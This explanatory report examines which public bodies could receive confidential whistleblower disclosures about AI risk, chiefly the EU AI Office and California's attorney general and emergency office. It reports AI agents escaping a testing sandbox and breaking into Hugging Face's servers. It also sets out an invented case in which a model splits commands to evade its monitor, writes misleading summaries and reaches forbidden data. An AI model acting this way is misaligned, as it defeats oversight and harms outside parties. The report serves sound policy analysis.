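# Which public bodies could receive confidential disclosures about AI risk today

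## What a receiving body must be able to do

Workers who learn of a crime or a serious danger at their company can often take the evidence to a public authority. In the United States, a federal statute forbids railways to punish staff who report safety hazards, and people who report securities fraud can receive a share of the resulting fine. Few such arrangements exist for AI. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models (California law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations), and they often use a new model internally before anyone outside has seen it. The people who work there hold any evidence that a model is dangerous or that the company has hidden something about it. They need a receiving body, meaning a public body that can take a disclosure, keep it confidential, understand it and act on it.

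In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened the first official channel meant specifically for AI professionals. The other candidates, as of December 2026, would take on this work alongside their main business. They are California's attorney general and its emergency-services office, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, inspectors general, the committees and members of Congress, and the organisations that handle standards and reports of software flaws.

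### Who holds the evidence

An insider is an employee, former employee, contractor or outside evaluator who learned something through work. Employees see the most, including training plans, monitoring logs and unpublished safety tests. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), by Bullock and Arnold of LawAI, a research institute for AI law, argues that the people who helped build a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks. This argument is strongest for dangers that arise before release, when customers and academics cannot test the model.

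Contractors and evaluators see less, and the law covers them less well. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He says in the podcast's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that he told OpenAI's board he was worried the testing was too thin, and that the company then removed him from the programme. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, that volunteer testers often fall outside whistleblower statutes. They add that because safety researchers raise problems as part of their ordinary duties, an employer in some states can argue that their reports are not protected disclosures.

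Evidence from other industries suggests that insiders matter more than any other source. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and by the last report more than 80% had done so. Because the lists contain only famous and successful cases, the retaliation figure may not hold for whistleblowers in general. The shift towards outside reporting is better supported, because the paper cites an earlier study without that bias that found the same pattern.

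### Why the choice of recipient matters

Someone with bad news about an AI company can go to a manager, the company's own reporting line, a private safety organisation, a journalist or a public body. Internal lines have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's runs through its legal department, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted in December 2025, and that department would also have to defend the company. According to the same article, journalists usually hear from people who have already tried the official routes and failed. What happens to insiders who deal with private safety organisations became a subject of debate in October 2026.

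On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July 2026 breach, in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the breach independently.

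The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, and each also gave a separate explanation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collected these explanations. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to that mailbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they denied leaking to the press and denied any impropriety with METR, and they warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

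OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct but disclosed no specific acts, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Karl Koch and two co-authors, sides firmly with the researchers. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so the piece is better evidence of what the researchers say than of what happened.

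Whichever account is right, the legal protection the three could expect probably depended on who received the disclosure. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, bars employers from punishing staff who report a violation of law to the government or inside the company. A private evaluator is neither a government body nor part of the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one.

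There is a reasonable argument for the law to steer insiders toward public officials instead of METR or the newspapers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a statute protecting every disclosure would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee. Public disclosure could also help hostile states or criminals reproduce a dangerous capability. But the argument works only if some public official can interpret an evaluation log as well as METR can.

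### What insiders said in 2025

In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the non-profit that Koch founded in Berlin, surveyed people working at frontier AI companies. According to Labenz's summary of the results on his podcast, none of the respondents were confident that regulators would understand their concerns, let alone act on them. Roughly half doubted their own ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

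Insiders' comments also reflect the lack of an obvious place to go. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes one respondent who wanted a dedicated channel so that insiders would be sure they were allowed to use it. Insiders had little more trust in internal procedures. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

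The 2025 survey results are best read as a list of the doubts a receiving body has to overcome, because they don't reliably measure how common each doubt is. Neither AIWI's announcement nor Labenz's summary gives the number of respondents, so "every one" could mean a dozen people or two hundred. The 170 people Koch mentions on the podcast are a different group, governance researchers whom AIWI interviewed. AIWI exists to help whistleblowers, Labenz has given it money, and people who answer its questions may well be more worried than their colleagues. The answers also predate the EU channel. AIWI has since begun a second survey, with ethics approval from Coventry University, which was still collecting responses in mid-2026.

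### Four tests

Those doubts translate into four tests for any candidate: technical capacity, legal authority, confidentiality and track record.

A body has technical capacity if it employs people who can interpret training logs and test transcripts, has the computing power to repeat an experiment, and can get access to the model in question. Access is usually the hardest part, because the model may never have left the company. Ganz and Koch would accept an agency that has "ready access to" expertise without keeping it on staff. That is realistic for a small office, but each outside expert it consults also learns about the disclosure.

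The body must be legally authorized to receive disclosures, so that insiders who write to it keep the protection the law gives to disclosures made to official recipients. It also needs the power to compel evidence, through a subpoena or a demand for documents, because a single insider rarely has all the evidence and the company will not volunteer the rest. Finally, it needs a remedy, such as a fine, a court order or an instruction to stop. An agency that can only refer a case has to find another agency that will take it.

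To keep a disclosure confidential, a receiving body must protect the source's identity and the content, which may include trade secrets or instructions that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It must also control onward sharing, which insiders may easily overlook. An agency's promise of confidentiality offers little protection if it can forward the file to a second agency that has promised nothing, or put the allegation to the company in words that only one team would recognise.

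A body's track record is how many technical tips it has handled, how quickly, and with what results. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish all of this in anonymised form, and they cite the deadlines in the EU's Whistleblowing Directive as a model: acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Doubt that anyone would act was among the most common deterrents to reporting in Beri and Baker's cases. Speed matters more in AI than in most of the industries they studied, because a company can train and deploy a model in less than three months. Where Beri and Baker could date the end of continuing wrongdoing, it had typically lasted about three years, so a three-month wait would not have changed much.

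### Confidentiality, anonymity and retaliation protection

People often confuse confidentiality, anonymity and retaliation protection, but an insider can have any one of them without the others. A disclosure is confidential when the receiving body knows who the source is, or what the material contains, and promises not to reveal it. It is anonymous when even the receiving body does not know who the source is. Retaliation protection is law that forbids the employer from punishing the source and provides a remedy, usually money or reinstatement, if the employer does so anyway.

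The EU channel launched with a platform that let people report anonymously and receive replies, and the AI Office promised not to pass on identifying information without the source's consent. But AIWI said at the launch that retaliation protection for reports of AI Act breaches would not start until August 2026, although it thought existing product-safety rules might already cover some of them. An employee in California will still lack this protection after that date, because it applies to employment under EU law. If the company works out who wrote the report, the AI Office's promise gives that employee no legal claim.

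In the reverse case, an engineer in San Francisco tells a manager that the company is breaking the law. Section 1102.5 protects the engineer from dismissal, but the complaint is not secret, because the employer received it.

A source can also be identified without anyone breaking a promise. If a regulator's letter to the company includes a document that only five people could access, the company can narrow its search to those five. A source who does remain anonymous may struggle to win a retaliation claim, which generally requires showing that the employer knew or suspected who made the report.

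### American rules on keeping and giving secrets

Three federal statutes affect several of the American candidates. Two cover what officials may release, and one covers what an insider may hand over.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including the company that a tip is about, can ask a federal executive agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private in practice and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Exemption 7 covers records compiled for law-enforcement purposes, where release could cause one of six listed harms, including interference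 with enforcement proceedings and exposure of a confidential source. In *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), the Court declined to presume that everyone who gives information to the FBI does so in confidence.

Both exemptions are therefore easier to invoke if the agency promised confidentiality, preferably in writing, when it received the material. Exemption 7 is also easier for enforcement bodies to use. An institute that tests models and drafts voluntary guidance would have trouble describing a tip as a law-enforcement record, so it would have to rely on the separate personal-privacy exemption to withhold the source's name.

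Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) allow an agency to refuse a request, but do not by themselves require it to. For business secrets, the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, does require it. A federal employee who reveals trade secrets learned on the job, without legal authorisation, faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from the job. This should reassure an insider who worries that a sensitive training method will become public. The Act does less to protect the insider personally, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that private parties cannot sue under it. A source whose name an official revealed therefore could not use it to recover damages. Neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act governs state offices, which have their own records laws, and FOIA does not cover Congress.

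The third statute protects the person making the disclosure. Employees who reveal trade secrets can face civil suits and, in some cases, prosecution. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act, in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has granted immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if the insider meets certain conditions. The insider must make the disclosure in confidence to an attorney or a federal, state or local official, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as quoted by LawAI.

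Officials in Brussels and London are not on the list of recipients, and a message to an agency's public comment page would not be in confidence. The text also covers only trade-secret law, so a company might still sue over a broken nondisclosure agreement. According to LawAI, courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but the threat of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet.

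The words "suspected violation of law" limit the immunity the most. An insider need not prove a violation, or even be right about it, but must suspect the company of breaking a law. The immunity does not cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law, however grave it is. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests find that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misdescribes the results in public. Writing in mid-2025, they considered it highly uncertain whether even that would be illegal. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has since made some cases of this kind clearer, but not all.

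### Two test disclosures

The candidate bodies can be compared using two invented cases, one on each side of that line. In both, the insider is a research engineer who lives and works in California. The employer is a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is among the companies with the heaviest duties under SB 53. It also sells its models in the European Union, so the EU's AI Act applies to it.

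In the concealed incident, the company is using an unreleased model to write and run code on its own systems. Over nine days, the model works out which commands trigger the automated monitor. It splits those commands into harmless-looking pieces, writes misleading summaries of what it has done, and gains access to a store of training data that it had no permission to change. Nobody had set this up as a test. An engineer notices, and an internal review concludes that the model deceived the monitor. The company repairs the monitor, keeps using the model and tells no authority, although SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, including this kind of deception. Three weeks later, the company states publicly that its monitoring has found no case of a model evading oversight during internal use.

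The engineer has the transcripts, the monitor's scores, the internal review and a message thread in which a manager decides against reporting. A receiving body would have to judge whether the transcripts show deception or an ordinary malfunction, obtain the logs that the engineer does not have, and avoid drawing the company's suspicion to the eleven people who could open the review. The trade-secret immunity should apply if the recipient is an American official, because the missing report and the false statement both give grounds to suspect a violation.

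In the lawful danger case, the company plans a training run that will start in six weeks and last three months. AI agents will choose many of the training tasks and rewrite parts of the training code, and staff will review only a sample of the changes. Four members of the safety team have written a memo arguing that the resulting model could learn to conceal its aims, and that the company's monitoring would probably miss this. The executives read and discuss the memo, then decide to go ahead. The company has followed its safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks, which leaves this decision to the executives. It has also made no false public statements. Other competent researchers at the company think the memo overstates the danger.

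The engineer who shares the four authors' fears has the memo and the training plan, and the plan contains some of the company's most valuable secrets. Without a suspected violation, the immunity does not cover disclosing the plan, even to a federal official in strict confidence. The engineer could leave the plan out and describe the danger in general terms, but then the receiving body could not check the engineer's opinion. Even with the full plan, the body would need either some power over conduct that breaks no rule or enough standing for the company to listen without that power. If it took the three months that the EU directive allows for feedback, its answer would arrive about halfway through the training run.

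## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Office. Article 2, in the July 2026 text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) marked up, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Office's main weakness as a recipient of disclosures is that much of what insiders know concerns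 models that no company has placed on any market.

### The whistleblower tool

On 24 November 2025 the Office opened an online whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to an AI provider. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People outside the EU can also use it, and AIWI gives the example of an employee in California.

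The Commission asks for information about practices that may breach the Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Regulators more often ask only about breaches of the rules they enforce. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, a commentary by a charity that supports whistleblowers, interprets this request as covering the internal governance of AI companies.

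A source can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The tool then gives the source a secure inbox, where the Office can post questions and the source can answer anonymously. This makes the tool much more useful for technical evidence than a one-way tip line, because an official who cannot tell whether a transcript shows deception or a malfunction can ask for the commands that came just before it.

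Three staff members receive all the reports. The Office adopted its consent rule voluntarily, since EU law imposes that standard on national authorities but not on the Commission. AIWI, which advised on the drafting of the policies, calls the protections strong on paper but says it cannot verify them in practice. The consent rule covers only information that identifies the source. Three people can hardly assess every kind of technical evidence themselves, so a description of an experiment may well be shared more widely inside the Office than the source's name.

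The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It then has three months to report on what it has done, or six in exceptional cases. If a report belongs with a national authority, the Office refers the source to the right channel.

An insider could easily confuse the whistleblower tool with the Commission's AI Act Complaint Tool, which is open to anyone but requires users to give their identity and contact details. The complaint tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of general-purpose model providers, so an insider with evidence about a frontier model needs the whistleblower tool.

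It is unclear how many people have used the whistleblower tool. Neither the European Commission's page describing it nor its announcement that enforcement had begun, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives any figures. Without a count or any anonymised outcomes, insiders can judge the tool only by the Office's promises.

### Protection against retaliation since August 2026

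For its first eight months, the AI Office's reporting tool offered confidentiality but little other protection. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. The Directive requires every member state to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches in listed areas of EU law, whether to national or EU bodies. It protects volunteers as well as employees and contractors, which helps unpaid model testers, whom American statutes often leave out.

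A source who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable grounds, at the time, to believe that the information was true and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. An employer that then dismisses or demotes the source has to prove that it did so for another reason. Someone who reported anonymously keeps this protection if the company later identifies them. The Directive also treats disclosing trade secrets as lawful when the source meets its conditions and reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

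None of this binds an employer directly. A directive requires governments to legislate, and each member state has passed its own statute and has its own courts and remedies. An engineer dismissed from a company's Paris office would sue in France under French law, and the AI Office could not order reinstatement. Staff in London have to rely on British law.

The same structure leaves an employee in California unprotected, because EU law does not govern the employment contract. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects reports of suspected breaches of federal, state or local law, which does not include the AI Act. The US immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover such a report either. If the company misled its investors, an employee who reports to both the Securities and Exchange Commission and the AI Office may still keep the SEC's whistleblower protection.

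A weaker safeguard does extend to workers in the United States. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and Meta has not. An engineer could not sue under the code, but the Office could reasonably ask a signatory why it had dismissed someone who gave it information.

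### What the Office can compel

Until August 2026 the Office could only ask companies to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its current powers, which build on one another. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can then require the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

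Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to companies that refuse information or access, or that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Christoph gives a lower limit for refusals, 1% or €7.5 million, but this doesn't match Article 101. For an insider this may be the most useful provision in the Act, because a company that has hidden something must either admit it when the Office asks or risk a second offence.

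The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, provides for broader access than the AI Act's own wording suggests. It lists source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Office can request every level of access that the company's employees have, and more. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Private evaluators cannot normally negotiate terms this strong.

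In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious harm and it has provisionally found that the company breached the Act.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also trigger these powers. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the Office may refuse the request. An insider who knows a panel member might be tempted to write to them instead of using the tool. The members have signed confidentiality declarations, but a vote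 on an alert would put the insider's evidence before dozens of people, most of whom work at universities and research organisations.

The Commission may be slow to use its powers. Christoph compares the AI Office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. That team, which had more staff than the AI Office and long experience of competition cases, opened proceedings against X within months but issued no fines in its first year. American pressure may slow the AI Office further. In Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the Irish MEP Michael McNamara warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

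### What happens to a source's documents

Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. It also requires the authorities to delete data once they no longer need it. Experts whom the Commission appoints have the same duty. The EU's law on public access to documents also lets the Commission refuse a request that would harm personal privacy, or one that would harm commercial interests or an investigation unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. These rules should reasonably reassure an insider who fears that a training method will leak to a competitor.

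The file is harder to keep from the accused company, which has a right to see the evidence if it faces a fine. Under the implementing act, the company gets nothing until the Commission sends it preliminary findings. It then receives the documents that those findings cite, with confidential passages removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the rest of the file without redactions, provided they do not share the contents with the company. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

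Whistleblowers may not expect that, under Article 9 of the implementing act, people who voluntarily give the Commission documents in a proceeding agree that it may grant this access. The Commission can also set a deadline for them to mark what is confidential, and if they miss it, may assume that nothing is. These provisions seem to be written for companies, such as competitors who submit evidence, and a tip that arrives before any proceeding begins may fall outside them. But the tool's consent rule is a policy of the Office, while the implementing act is law. Before sending an original document that only a few people could have opened, an insider could ask through the inbox how the Office reconciles the two.

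### Staff and outside experts

The Office probably has several dozen staff who could interpret an evaluation log. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

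On 31 July the Commission presented an enlarged team. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that 38 additional people would monitor AI companies, and that the Commission can interview company staff during investigations. The 38 may include some of the same people as Stan's 36, since the figures are so close. If all 38 are new, the number working on frontier models has roughly doubled. Either way, the Office remains far below the 160 staff that the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Its workload has also grown, since it now supervises AI products whose maker also built the underlying model.

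The Office makes up some of the difference by drawing on more relevant outside expertise than most regulators could. Bertuzzi reports that it uses a pool of specialised AI safety firms as well as the Scientific Panel. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser on testing and evaluation. The panel includes some of the best-known researchers in the field, among them Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how well people can monitor models, and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.

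The Commission's power to appoint outside evaluators is more awkward to use on an insider's tip. Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission must consider whether the expert has shared staff, ownership or funding with the company, or has had a contract with any provider in the previous twelve months. The best evaluators often earn their living by testing models for the developers. METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, for example, would probably count against it in an evaluation of OpenAI. The company may also object to the experts' independence, so it learns who will examine its model. Both rules make sense for a fair investigation, but they shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

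### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach came two weeks before the new powers took effect. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them in a sandbox cut off from the internet, with some safeguards disabled so that the tests would show their full ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the models, working as agents, had used an internal software store called Artifactory to pass messages to one another in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. They then found a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public, also took part.

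OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run, according to the company's own findings, reported in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* investigation that drew on internal emails. According to the investigation, two employees had also told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and the employees said no new security measures followed.

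These are the insiders a receiving body is meant to hear from, and the EU tool had been open since the previous November. Even if they had used it that spring, the Office could not have forced OpenAI to answer. It could have asked the company informally about its sandbox, and that might have led an executive to re-examine it.

The Office learned of the breach from OpenAI. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters) reports that, at a briefing on 31 July, a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public. Anthropic's incident involved Claude models that had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. These disclosures reflect well on the Office's relations with the companies, but they are no evidence that it would have learned of the incidents if the companies had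 preferred to keep quiet.

The formal stage began on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, when the Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document, headed "Simple request for information", was more complicated than its heading suggests. He also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

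In October it became clear that the incidents were part of this effort. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to the makers of the most advanced models and covered security, including whether the models ran in environments they could not escape. On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen named neither company in her speech in Dublin that day, so the claim of an investigation rests on Euronews' reporting. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarizing the Euronews report, says that both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office had judged insufficient. The coverage does not make clear whether the two companies received a separate set of questions after the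 August round.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The investigation may fail on a question of scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage, and it was running a test at the time. The lawyers cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) conclude that the exemption covers such testing. Similarly, the Act's preamble states that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights.

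The argument for coverage relies on other parts of the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the development, sale or use of their models, and the word "development" would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, its duties for that model applied in July, whatever the other model's status. It is also odd to describe a break-in at another company's live systems as a purely internal process or as mere testing.

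The Office's best argument is probably the one about GPT-5.6 Sol, since it does not depend on reading the exemption narrowly. It justifies questions about how OpenAI contained and monitored a commercial model, and OpenAI could not answer them without describing the whole test. The argument would not help if only an unreleased model had misbehaved. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape would not count. The EU's courts may have to settle the question if the Commission fines someone. Until then, an insider with evidence about an unreleased model cannot know whether the Act covers it.

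Released models can also raise a scope problem. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026), so a report about an older model may describe something that is not yet a breach.

### The two test disclosures

In the concealed incident, the engineer in California could send the transcripts, the monitor's scores and the internal review through the tool without giving a name. The Office has people who could interpret them and ask for more. Finding a breach of EU law would be harder. The company has not released the model and used it only on its own systems, so the exemption and the preamble both favour the company. The failure to report may not be a breach either. The AI Act defines a serious incident by actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, while SB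 53 explicitly covers deception of this kind. The Act also does not punish a false statement to the public as such.

The Office's best option would be to send the company a formal request asking, among other things, whether any model had evaded oversight during internal use. It could justify the question on the ground that the same monitoring protects models already on sale in Europe. The company would then have to give its own account of the incident or risk a fine under Article 101 for a false answer. To protect the engineer, the Office would have to put the same question to several developers at once, as the August requests show it can. A letter to one company about one nine-day period would direct suspicion to the eleven people who could open the review.

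The company would probably still search for the source. If it found the engineer, neither the Directive nor the trade-secret immunity would apply. A colleague in the company's Dublin office with the same evidence would be much better placed, because the burden of proof would favour the employee and there would be a defence for disclosing trade secrets. That colleague would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the matter fell within the AI Act, and the dispute over testing makes this less certain than it should be.

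The lawful danger case fits the tool's invitation surprisingly well, since the engineer can describe a risk to the public without alleging a breach. The Office would decide within fourteen working days whether the case fell within its competence, which would be about three weeks before the training run begins. It would also have access to people suited to judge the memo, since several members of the Scientific Panel work on the question that divides the company's researchers, whether monitoring would catch a model that had learned to conceal its aims.

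But the Office could not stop the run. Article 93 concerns models that a company offers or will offer in the EU, and interim measures require a provisional finding of an infringement. A qualified alert requires a concrete risk from an identifiable model, and this model does not exist yet. The Office's remaining leverage is that the company presumably wants to sell the finished model in the EU, and would then have to show how it had assessed the risks of developing it. An official could raise this before the run starts, and a company that expects to need the Office's goodwill might agree to have staff review more of the agents' code changes. It might instead decide that the Office has no authority over a training run in California, and on the present reading of Article 2(8) it would have a reasonable legal argument.

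The engineer would take a considerable risk in having that conversation, because the details of the training plan that would persuade an expert would also reveal the source to the company. A general description would be safer, and it might still be enough for the Office to ask every major developer how much of its training code AI agents now write and how much of that code people check.

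## California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services

California can offer an engineer in San Francisco the legal protection that the AI Office cannot. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, divides reports between two offices. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, takes reports of AI incidents. The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, takes disclosures from employees and is the only official who can sue a company for breaking SB 53. An employee who sends good evidence to the wrong office can lose the protection.

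### Two routes into the state government

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months.

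Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as companies. The portal belongs to the state's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A report gives the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OES must review reports from companies, but it only "may" review those from the public. An employee who reports an incident without the company's approval presumably counts as a member of the public.

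SB 53 lets employees make disclosures to the attorney general through an existing hotline, which section 1102.7 of the Labor Code already required. The hotline takes calls about possible violations of any state or federal law, and the attorney general does not appear to have opened a more specialised channel for AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, explains that the attorney general refers hotline calls to the appropriate government authority. That works for a complaint about pollution or wages, where another agency has jurisdiction. But only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so whoever sorts the calls has to recognise an AI case and send it to lawyers in the same office.

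The Act also protects disclosures to "a federal authority", without defining the term. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* doubts whether the term includes members of Congress, and asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The Act almost certainly means California's, because it requires the attorney general to report to the state Legislature on the disclosures received.

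### Incidents and catastrophic risks

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

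Only the deception category covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by limiting certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm, a change they made late in the process.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

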